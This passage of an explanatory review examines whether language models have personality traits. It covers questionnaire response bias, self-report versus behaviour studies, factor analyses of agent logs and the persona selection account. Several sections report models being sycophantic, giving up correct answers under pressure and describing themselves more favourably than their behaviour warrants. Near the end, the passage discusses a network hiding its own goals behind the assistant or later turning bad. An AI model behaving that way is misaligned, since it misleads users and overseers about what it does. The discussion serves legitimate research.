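A negative correlation therefore means that the respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and a positive correlation means the opposite. Rearranging the formula gives (1 + ρ)/2 as the share of the variance due to bias.

The same two averages give estimates of trait and bias for each respondent. The trait estimate is the scale's midpoint, 3, plus half the difference between the forward and reverse averages. The bias estimate is half the sum of the averages, minus the midpoint. A person who averages 4.2 on the forward extraversion items and 1.8 on the reverse ones has a trait estimate of 3 + (4.2 − 1.8)/2 = 4.2 and a bias of (4.2 + 1.8)/2 − 3 = 0. Her answers to both kinds of item indicate that she is extraverted. A model that averages 3.6 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse ones has a trait estimate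 of 3 + (3.6 − 3.4)/2 = 3.1 and a bias of (3.6 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.5.

A researcher who gave this model only the forward items would record an extraversion score of 3.6 and consider it outgoing. If another researcher used only the reverse items, they would rescore 3.4 as 2.6 and consider the model reserved, even though it had only leaned towards agreement both times. Sühr and colleagues measured the gap between forward and reverse items in 2023. That gap is twice the bias in this formula, so their figures imply a bias of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 for GPT-4.

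### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 post-trained models. Anyone can download 46 of them, and these range from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary: three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen and one each of Gemini and Grok. Each model rated the 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation, and the researchers compared the results with the answers that 20,993 people had given to the same items. For each trait, they correlated respondents' averages on the forward and reverse items:

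| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

For every trait, the correlations for people and for models have opposite signs. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations for the models fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts the bias share at roughly 78% or more. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse items that contain a negation, so the problem is not that models misread negated statements.

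They then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, with answers from 1,507 people. Some are questionnaires, and others are tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. The same bias can affect the tasks. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will look like a risk-taker.

The 29 measures differ widely in how many of their items are reverse-keyed, and this predicted almost perfectly how reliable the models' answers looked. The reason follows from the formula. After the usual rescoring, and ignoring noise, a forward item equals θ + b and a reverse item equals θ − b, where θ is the trait and b is the bias. The trait makes all the items correlate with each other. The bias raises the correlation between two items of the same kind and lowers it between a forward and a reverse item. When a measure has equal numbers of each kind, these effects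 of the bias nearly cancel over all the pairs, so the answers can look reliable only if the items share a trait.

On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. This relationship held under every change of procedure Meyer and colleagues tried, such as showing the model its earlier answers or reversing the order of the options. A high alpha on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items is therefore no evidence that models have the trait the questionnaire is named after.

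The ten proprietary models were less biased, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about as strong as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as strong on openness and extraversion. The forward and reverse averages still correlated positively across these ten models, though less than in the whole set. Among the 46 open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

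Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people, because individual people's figures contain random error. By this comparison, even the proprietary models are clearly more biased than humans. But averaging also removes real bias, because people who lean towards agreement offset those who lean towards disagreement. A single model's bias is not offset in this way, so the comparison makes the models look more biased relative to individual people than they are.

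The origin of the bias is unclear. Some of the 56 models leaned towards the high end of the scale, which post-training could plausibly cause by making models too ready to agree, but others leaned towards the low end. A given model's bias was fairly constant within one type of measure, so in that sense it is a lasting tendency on which models differ. A 1960 paper by Couch and Keniston, which Meyer and colleagues cite, treated readiness to agree as a personality variable in people. In the models, however, the bias carries over poorly from questionnaires to tasks, so it is more like one of the fixed, separate habits of the second imaginary town than like a broad trait.

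### When four traits become one

In a larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) began by assessing the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items are suitable for what they are supposed to measure in language models. The original items, written for people, fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

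Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so a single answer is almost no help in identifying the model that gave it. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the inventories don't capture meaningful differences between models. But how much the 3% matters depends on what makes up the other 97%. If it were mostly unsystematic variation between single answers, the average of 100 answers would have a reliability of 100 × 0.03 / (1 + 99 × 0.03), or 0.76, by the formula used earlier for a person's weekly average. Averages could then rank models fairly consistently.

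The second finding is more damaging to the idea of a human-like structure. Four of the five dimensions merged, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the inventory was measuring practically one thing under four names. The third finding may help to explain this. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models post-trained to follow instructions, the scores of the post-trained versions had shifted towards socially desirable traits. (How post-training does this is a matter for a later section.)

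Separate traits can merge in a sample of models if a difference in training shifts them together. Suppose half the models are base models and half are post-trained, and post-training raises both agreeableness and conscientiousness by 0.4 points. Within each half, the two traits vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.06. The gap between the halves adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the variance of each trait and to their covariance. The correlation over the whole sample is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06²), or 0.92. Yet among models with the same kind of training, the more agreeable ones would be no more likely to be conscientious. Mixing weak and strong models could have the same effect. A very high correlation across a mixed set of models may therefore reflect one difference in how developers made them, and the correlation might be quite different among models with similar training.

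The single large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires may have a similar source. One of them, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably, and models' scores on it correlated at 0.91 with the component, ignoring the sign. This suggests that models differ mainly in how favourably they present themselves. But Plisiecki and colleagues derived the scores from patterns in the models' own answers rather than from the usual scoring key, so the questionnaire may not have measured favourable self-presentation in models.

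### Whether the models have no traits

Both large studies show that a Big Five questionnaire doesn't measure in language models what it measures in people. Zierahn and colleagues say so directly. Meyer and colleagues ask whether the problem is in the instruments or the models, and they warn against concluding too early that models have no dispositions. The warning is justified, because their main test examines only how models differ, not what they have in common.

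Two models could both have an agreeableness of 4.3, but one with a bias of +0.3 and the other with a bias of −0.3. The first would average 4.6 on items such as "I am kind" and 2.0 on items such as "I am rude", and the second would average 4.0 and 1.4. Both describe themselves as kind and not rude. But the model with the higher average on one kind of item also has the higher average on the other, so the correlation is positive, and bias accounts for all of the variance between the models. A set of models that post-training had made equally agreeable would therefore fail the test, however stable and genuine their agreeableness was, and so would a group of people who were all equally kind.

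Something like this probably applies to the best-known chatbots. When a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait, as the Big Five Inventory-2 does, any tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content cancels out of the score. ChatGPT-4o's score of 4.74 for open-mindedness therefore means that it averaged 3.48 points higher on the forward items than on the reverse ones. Since both averages must fall between 1 and 5, its bias can have been at most 0.26 in either direction. It must have agreed with most of the statements that describe an open-minded person and rejected most of those that describe the opposite, which a system that ignored their content could not do. The flattering profile is a real regularity in how the model answers, even if it is little evidence of how the model behaves.

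Giving desirable answers is therefore different from response bias, although both distort self-reports. As Meyer and colleagues point out, someone who wants to look good agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am rude". Their formula counts this as trait because it moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions. Subtracting the response bias doesn't remove it, so even a perfectly balanced questionnaire can't distinguish a kind respondent from one that only claims to be kind.

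Meyer and colleagues found most of their models near the midpoint of every trait, which seems to contradict the flattering profiles. The choice of models is a likely reason. The studies with flattering profiles tested mainly well-known chatbots, while half of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. A small model whose answers barely depend on an item's content will average near the midpoint once its bias is removed. Meyer and colleagues also asked each item in a separate conversation, which may matter if chatbots describe themselves more favourably when a conversation contains a series of personality questions.

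The number of small models also affects the headline figures, because each model counts once and a little-used model with a billion parameters counts as much as GPT-5.4. Suppose that among 46 weak models the standard deviation is 0.2 for the trait and 0.6 for the bias, and that among ten strong models it is 0.3 for the trait and 0.15 for the bias. If both groups have the same averages, the forward and reverse means correlate at about +0.72 across all 56 models, close to what Meyer and colleagues found. Among the ten strong models alone, the correlation would be −0.60, not far from the human range. The 81–90% could therefore in principle arise even if every strong model answered in a human-like way.

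The results don't settle whether strong models differ more in bias or in traits. The correlation stayed positive among the ten proprietary models, and dividing all the models at the median size hardly changed the link between reverse-keyed items and apparent reliability. That division is a weak check, though, because the "large" half begins at 7.5 billion parameters. Ten models is also a very small sample. If the observed correlation were 0.3, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.78. This excludes the human values, as Meyer and colleagues say, but it is too wide to show whether bias or traits vary more. The real uncertainty is even larger because three of the ten models are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.4.

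A set of only strong models from many developers would be more informative, but only about a dozen companies make such models, and they train them towards similar ideals. These studies give little support to the third of the four claims about personality in AI, that models differ from one another as people do. In people, trait differences are large and bias is small, whereas trait differences between models are small enough for a moderate bias to hide them. The studies leave the fourth claim, that a single system has a stable character, largely untested, because neither followed one model through many kinds of situation.

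The wording of the items is also a problem. "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, so a model's answer can hardly report a habit. Adapting the items evidently helps, but the merged dimensions in Zierahn and colleagues' study suggest that it doesn't restore the human structure. Models may differ in lasting ways, but along dimensions other than the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire written for language models. Its five factors reappeared when the developers split the data, but none clearly matched a Big Five trait.

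## Whether measured behaviour forms a trait pattern

Whether a model has traits depends on what it does, and in particular on whether its behaviours occur together and persist over time. A questionnaire shows only how the model describes itself. Researchers have begun to measure behaviour in card games, moral dilemmas, ordinary chats and long records of models at work. Most have also asked whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour, and usually it doesn't. Behaviour could still have a pattern that doesn't appear in self-descriptions.

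### How well the evidence agrees in people

Personality psychologists use self-reports, ratings by observers and records of behaviour, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds life outcomes as a fourth kind of evidence. In people, these measures agree only loosely. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same thing, such as self-control or willingness to take risks, correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, notes that people and their observers agree best about traits that are easy to see and not very flattering or embarrassing.

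The figures are low partly because a single behaviour is a poor sample of a person. If a quarter of the variance in a momentary behaviour lies between people, as in the earlier example, one moment correlates at √0.25, or 0.5, with a person's long-run average. A questionnaire that correlated at 0.6 with that average would correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, with the single moment. Questionnaires predict better over longer periods. Liu and colleagues point to long-term studies in which Big Five scores predicted divorce, success at work and death.

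A weak correlation between a model's self-report and its behaviour in one task therefore doesn't distinguish the model from people. A near-zero correlation between its self-report and its average behaviour over many samples would be a more serious failure.

### Coherent answers, unrelated choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models with the versions that developers had post-trained to follow instructions. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation (controlling one's impulses and pursuing goals) 27 times, under three prompts and three temperatures, which are settings that control how random a model's word choices are. The post-trained models' answers varied less on five of the six traits. Their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people,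 while the base models showed weaker and less consistent links.

The researchers then gave behavioural tasks to the six post-trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others lose them. A word-matching task measured whether the model paired the names of one social group with unpleasant words. To test honesty, the researchers asked it factual questions, had it state its confidence twice, and compared the two ratings with each other and with its accuracy. To test sycophancy, they recorded whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion.

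About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% had the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The weakness of the human links doesn't explain this, because if every true correlation were only 0.1 and each test used 27 runs, roughly nine in ten of the significant results would still have the correct direction.

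The largest models did better. Across all links, significant or not, the direction matched the human one in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the result for Qwen3 235B was distinguishable from chance, and one such result among 12 models could be luck.

A better defence of the models is that Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and task, so these figures mostly depend on whether small changes in a model's self-report across prompts and temperatures went with changes in its behaviour. But a lasting trait should hardly change with the temperature setting. Similarly, if a researcher asked one calm woman about her calmness 27 times, small variations in her answers probably wouldn't predict how she played cards, even if she were as calm as she claimed.

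This defence doesn't apply to the persona experiment, which deliberately created large differences. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly increased their reported agreeableness, with a coefficient (β) of 3.95. The analysis used a score to predict whether the persona was on, so each standard deviation of reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. Across three phrasings of the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the effect at the top of that range was significant but still small.

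An agreeable character arguably need not give way on a moral dilemma, since a kind person may hold firm views. But the second persona gave a similar result. Prompting for self-regulation raised reported self-regulation but didn't reliably change risk-taking in the card game. It also lowered reported agreeableness and openness, although both had risen with self-regulation in the post-trained models' ordinary answers. Persona prompts can readily change how a model writes, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with social media updates, but they seem to change its choices less easily.

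### The questionnaire, the conversation or the model

Much of the same team followed this up in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which asks whether the Big Five, the separation of questionnaire and task, or the models themselves were to blame. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four similar tasks and varied three things:

1. The questionnaire was either a Big Five inventory or one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts a specific action from a person's intention, attitude, sense of social pressure and sense of control. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the other questionnaire would ask whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this card game.
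2. The task followed in the same conversation, with the answers still in view, or in a separate one.
3. The variation within each model came from settings, such as temperature and system prompt, or from 30 personas.

In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20, while intentions reach about 0.47. The models showed the same ranking when the questionnaire and task shared a conversation. Under varied settings, the best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07 on the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks, while the specific questionnaire averaged 0.40. The table gives the specific questionnaire's results for all four tasks. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour under the same setting matched between the two kinds of conversation.

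| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was out of view. The self-reports stayed fairly similar (0.59), so the change was in behaviour. Each questionnaire presented one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked about. Much of the agreement within a conversation therefore came from the questionnaire influencing the task.

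The implicit bias result is odd because models produced more stereotypes in settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. They may be right, but anyone who relied on the models' stated intentions would have been misled.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive overall link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas made self-reports steadier across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore the link for any model that had lost it.

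All three explanations are therefore partly right. The Big Five is too broad to predict single tasks, a shared conversation creates agreement that wouldn't otherwise exist, and most models fail even with a specific questionnaire. People remember their questionnaire answers, so neither shared nor separate conversations match the human case exactly. But when the variation comes from settings, the near-zero Big Five correlations compare a model only with itself, so the earlier objection applies to them too.

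### What observers see and self-reports miss

Contreras compared 25 models from 17 developers by asking them about things that language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Their answers yielded five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

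To sample behaviour, he wrote 20 everyday prompts that invited these tendencies without requiring them, and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Then 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of the responses. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the whole set, except for responses from their own developer's models. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

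| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average of 0.51 in the last column shows that the models' responses differed in ways that two very different kinds of observer, people and model judges, could recognise. The average of 0.09 in the first column therefore means that the self-reports did not reflect most of those differences. If people and model judges had disagreed, the low average might have meant only that the models behaved alike, or that the ratings were too noisy to detect any difference.

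Guardedness is the clearest case. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect predictor could correlate with them at no more than √0.62, or 0.79. The judges' correlation of 0.63 is 80% of that maximum, but the models' self-reports correlated slightly negatively with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

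Verbosity is not clearly an exception, because with 25 models its correlation of 0.40 is compatible with no correlation. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with the people. That difference is only just significant, but it is a reason not to validate a model's questionnaire with other models' ratings alone.

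The question format may be part of the problem. Besides direct statements, the questionnaire included short scenarios with four possible responses, meant to measure the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so a model's agreement with "I tend to..." didn't predict even its choices in the written scenarios.

These results are stronger evidence that models differ visibly than that they have traits. Both groups of observers rated responses to the same 20 prompts, so their agreement can't show that the differences would recur with other prompts. The five factors also came from the questionnaire, so someone would have to analyse the behaviour itself to find out how many dimensions it has.

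### A theory of assistants in general

Self-reports could fail in this comparison and still be useful. They might not show whether a model is more cautious than other models but still identify which situations make it cautious. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models (three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning) and nine evaluations of behaviour. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

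When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04 on average. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When the researchers showed a model the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour at least as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. That last comparison is a little unfair because averaging several predictions reduces noise, but each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own.

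The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a rough picture of how AI assistants behave, adjusted in their own favour. For behaviours where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This fits the favourable questionnaire profiles. A model that has learned what assistants are like can give a stable, coherent and flattering description of an assistant that may have little to do with how that model differs from others.

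### Starting from behaviour

If self-reports are a poor guide, researchers can look for patterns in choices instead. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, called TRAIT. They expanded 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones, and wrote five everyday situations for each. In each situation, the model chose between actions typical of people high or low in the trait being tested.

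For agreeableness, eight models gave the same kind of answer in all five situations for only 11.7% of the descriptions. They split four to one for 36.4% and three to two for 51.9%. These figures nearly match the 12%, 36% and 52% expected if each answer were independent and had a 65% chance of being the agreeable one. If the answers were independent, knowing how a model handled one situation would barely help us predict how it would handle another based on the same description. For narcissism the answers were much more uniform, with all five alike for 61.2% of descriptions.

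As with people, a model's average behaviour over hundreds of situations could still be steady, and Liu and colleagues found that it was. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk-taking and yielding to pressure. Each scenario offered two sensible ways to act, so that a model couldn't just choose the more respectable one. In some scenarios the model said what it would do, in others it advised a user on daily life or a task, and in the rest it carried out the task. In one organisation scenario, for example, the choice was whether to sort bags of groceries or leave them as they were.

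Each model had a profile of 20 percentages. When the researchers split the scenarios in half, the two profiles of the same model correlated at 0.93 on average. The correlation across roles was lower, at 0.76. Profiles from the two kinds of advice correlated most strongly (0.89), while those from first-person choices and completed tasks correlated less (0.63). A model that favours improvisation in its first-person choices may therefore produce quite orderly work. Questionnaire scores on the same 20 patterns differed from measured behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where the questionnaire scores were often higher than the measured behaviour.

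The profile correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that the scenarios measure something repeatable, but weaker evidence of individual character. A profile correlation is high whenever the same percentages are much higher than the rest in both profiles, so any two models would have similar profiles if every model avoided ethical risks and finished its tasks. Liu and colleagues report profiles rather than factors, and they could hardly have extracted factors from 20 patterns with only nine models. The study shows stability within a role but doesn't test whether the 20 patterns group into traits.

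### Six factors in the records of 80 models

Factor analyses of model behaviour are rare. In *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, Müller and Sütterlin (2025) had raters use trait adjectives to describe 400 interview-like conversations with various models. The analysis produced five factors that differed from the human Big Five. The 400 cases were conversations rather than models, so the factors mix differences between models with differences between conversations. The ratings could also reflect raters' beliefs about which adjectives go together, a possibility long debated for memory-based ratings.

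Zhao and colleagues measured what AI agents did instead of using trait ratings. They collected 345,667 records of agents working on tasks from customer dialogue to software engineering, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. Another model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, using a list of ten kinds of action. The researchers turned the labels into 211 measures, such as how often an agent planned and what it did next, and added 107 measures of word use. They adjusted every measure for the task and for the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools.

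A measure then had to pass three tests. Random halves of a model's records on the same task had to agree, models that scored high on one task had to score high on others (with an average correlation of at least 0.3), and differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance. Only 79 of the 318 measures passed all three. The other three quarters therefore didn't behave like traits, although the measures were not designed to be traits.

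The surviving measures produced six factors. The researchers called the two action factors planful and deliberate, and the four language factors talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the least energetic. The factors hardly correlated with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and even extraversion and "energetic" correlated at only 0.07.

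This is the best evidence so far that models' behaviour has a pattern across tasks. It is weaker evidence of dense traits, because many of the measures overlap. An agent that plans often will also tend to plan in the same step as other actions and at several stages of the work, so a factor can emerge from one habit counted in several ways. The researchers also analysed actions and language separately, so the factors can't show whether planful agents talk differently from others. "Responsible" describes an agent's vocabulary and doesn't show that the agent acts responsibly.

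Differences in model age may also explain some of the structure. Newer models were more planful and scored lower on the responsible and energetic factors, and planful models succeeded more often. If developers changed several habits at once between generations, those habits will correlate across a sample of old and new models, just as traits can merge in a sample of base and post-trained models. Repeating the analysis among models of similar age and ability would show how much of the structure remains without those differences.

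### A test protocol

A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. It would need the following steps:

1. **Sample the situations.** Researchers list the kinds of work and conversation in which people use the models, and draw situations from each kind at random. They include first-person choices, advice and completed tasks, since profiles differ between these.

2. **Define behaviours without trait words.** "Changes a correct answer after one objection" is suitable, while "is agreeable" isn't. The list should include behaviours with quite different meanings that would go together in people, so that a correlation isn't just one habit under two names.

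3. **Repeat each situation.** Every model meets every situation several times, in new conversations and with different wordings.

4. **Use several raters who don't know which model they are rating.** Some should be people, and no model should rate its own developer's products. Each rater scores only one behaviour, as in Romer and Revelle's ideal method.

5. **Split the variance.** For one behaviour, the score of model *m* in situation *s* on run *r* is

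$$X_{msr} = \mu + M_m + S_s + (MS)_{ms} + E_{msr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, M is the model's general tendency, S is the effect of the situation on all models, MS is the model's particular reaction to that situation, and E is everything else, including disagreement between raters. If every model gives way more often on medical questions than on historical ones, that belongs to S. If one model does the reverse on every run, that belongs to MS.

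The reliability of a model's average over n_s situations with n_r runs each is then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_s + \sigma^2_E/(n_s n_r)}$$

Suppose the model accounts for 10% of the variance, the situation for 40%, their interaction for 20% and the rest for 30%. A hundred runs of one situation give a reliability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.003), or 0.33. Five runs of each of twenty situations give 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.003), or 0.88, with the same number of responses. Repeating one question is therefore a poor way to measure character, however consistent the answers are. If the interaction were large and repeated from run to run, models would resemble the second imaginary town, with its lasting but unrelated habits.

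6. **Look for factors in the averages.** The analysis should use models of similar age and ability, and the factors should reappear with new situations and when the researchers leave out any one developer. This needs more models than most studies have had. Contreras estimates that confirming even a single correlation of 0.40 would take about 50.

7. **Predict unseen situations.** Researchers set aside whole kinds of situation, fix their predictions, and only then collect the results. They also calculate how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise. The baseline is the average behaviour of the other models in the same situation, which in Blandfort and Pawar's data already correlated at 0.53 with a model's behaviour. Only an improvement on this baseline is evidence about the individual model.

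If a model's past rate of giving way under pressure predicted its future rate, that would show a stable habit. To show a trait, its other behaviours would have to predict that rate before anyone had observed the model under pressure. Researchers could make this prediction twice, once using correlations estimated from other models and once using correlations from people who had done comparable tasks. If the human correlations worked about as well, the pattern of correlations would be human-like as well as dense.

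## How training and experience give one system a stable character

Comparing many models can't show whether behaviours depend on one another within a single model. To find out, researchers have to change something in one model and see what else changes.

### From many voices to one default

A base model has no particular character, because it continues whatever text it receives in whatever voice fits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. A woman asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model has him write a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model must keep track of what each character knows and wants. A base model can even serve as a rough assistant. In 2021, researchers placed 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question,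 which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Post-training makes the helpful character the default. Some developers also train for particular traits, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls character training. In Anthropic's version, as described by the company's Amanda Askell, researchers list traits the model should have, and the model invents questions that would bring out each one. It then writes several replies and ranks them by how well they express the trait. Two traits may therefore appear together in a model just because the researchers listed both.

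The default character also depends on the format of the input. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that normally identifies a user's message. The model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, rather than writing the poem.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They call this the persona selection model and don't claim that the idea is new. If they are right, rewarding a certain reply in training should make the assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

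A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.98 that the assistant is honest, 0.01 that it is malicious and 0.01 that it is careless. An honest programmer writes code with a security flaw 1% of the time, a malicious one 50% and a careless one 30%. After one example of flawed code, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of an honest assistant to 0.55. After two, it is 0.03, and the probability of a malicious one is 0.71. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, all three characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities wouldn't change.

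Some odd results of training fit this account. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

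Marks and colleagues also cite human-like behaviour as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" when it explains why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is their weakest evidence, because the theory can also accommodate behaviour that isn't human-like. When Claude Haiku 4.5 denied and then confirmed in a single reply that 3 + 5 = 8, they suggested that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but if such behaviour is only poor execution, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

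The evidence from inside the networks is better, because it could have come out differently. The network represents the assistant mostly with the features it uses for people and fictional characters, although post-training could have built new ones from scratch. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may overcount inherited features, because these may be easier to interpret than new ones.

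It is uncertain how much of a system's behaviour the character explains. On one view, the network is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that has its own goals and only plays the assistant. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these, the network might contain a simple router that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim. The assistant could also be a part played by another human-like character, as an actor plays Hamlet. Or the network could be following a story in which a helpful assistant later turns bad, in which case its steady record would be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

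One experiment counts against the strictest form of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin, with heads meaning a harmless task about dice and tails meaning helping to poison a city's water. They stopped just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 25 such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave heads and tails about even odds. The preferences that post-training created therefore affect text outside the assistant's own replies, which would not happen if the model were purely simulating users and assistants.

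### Persona vectors

If a trait has a representation inside the network, researchers should be able to find it and change it. Chen and colleagues developed a method for this in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains its steps:

1. Researchers name and describe a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
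2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. At one layer of the network, the researchers average the activations over each response. They then subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it, as Geng and colleagues did for the two ends of a scale. The difference is the persona vector:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

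4. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (4, 2) in responses with the trait and (1, 1) in responses without it, the vector is the difference, (3, 1). With an α of 0.5, adding half of that vector to an activation of (2, 2) gives (3.5, 2.5).

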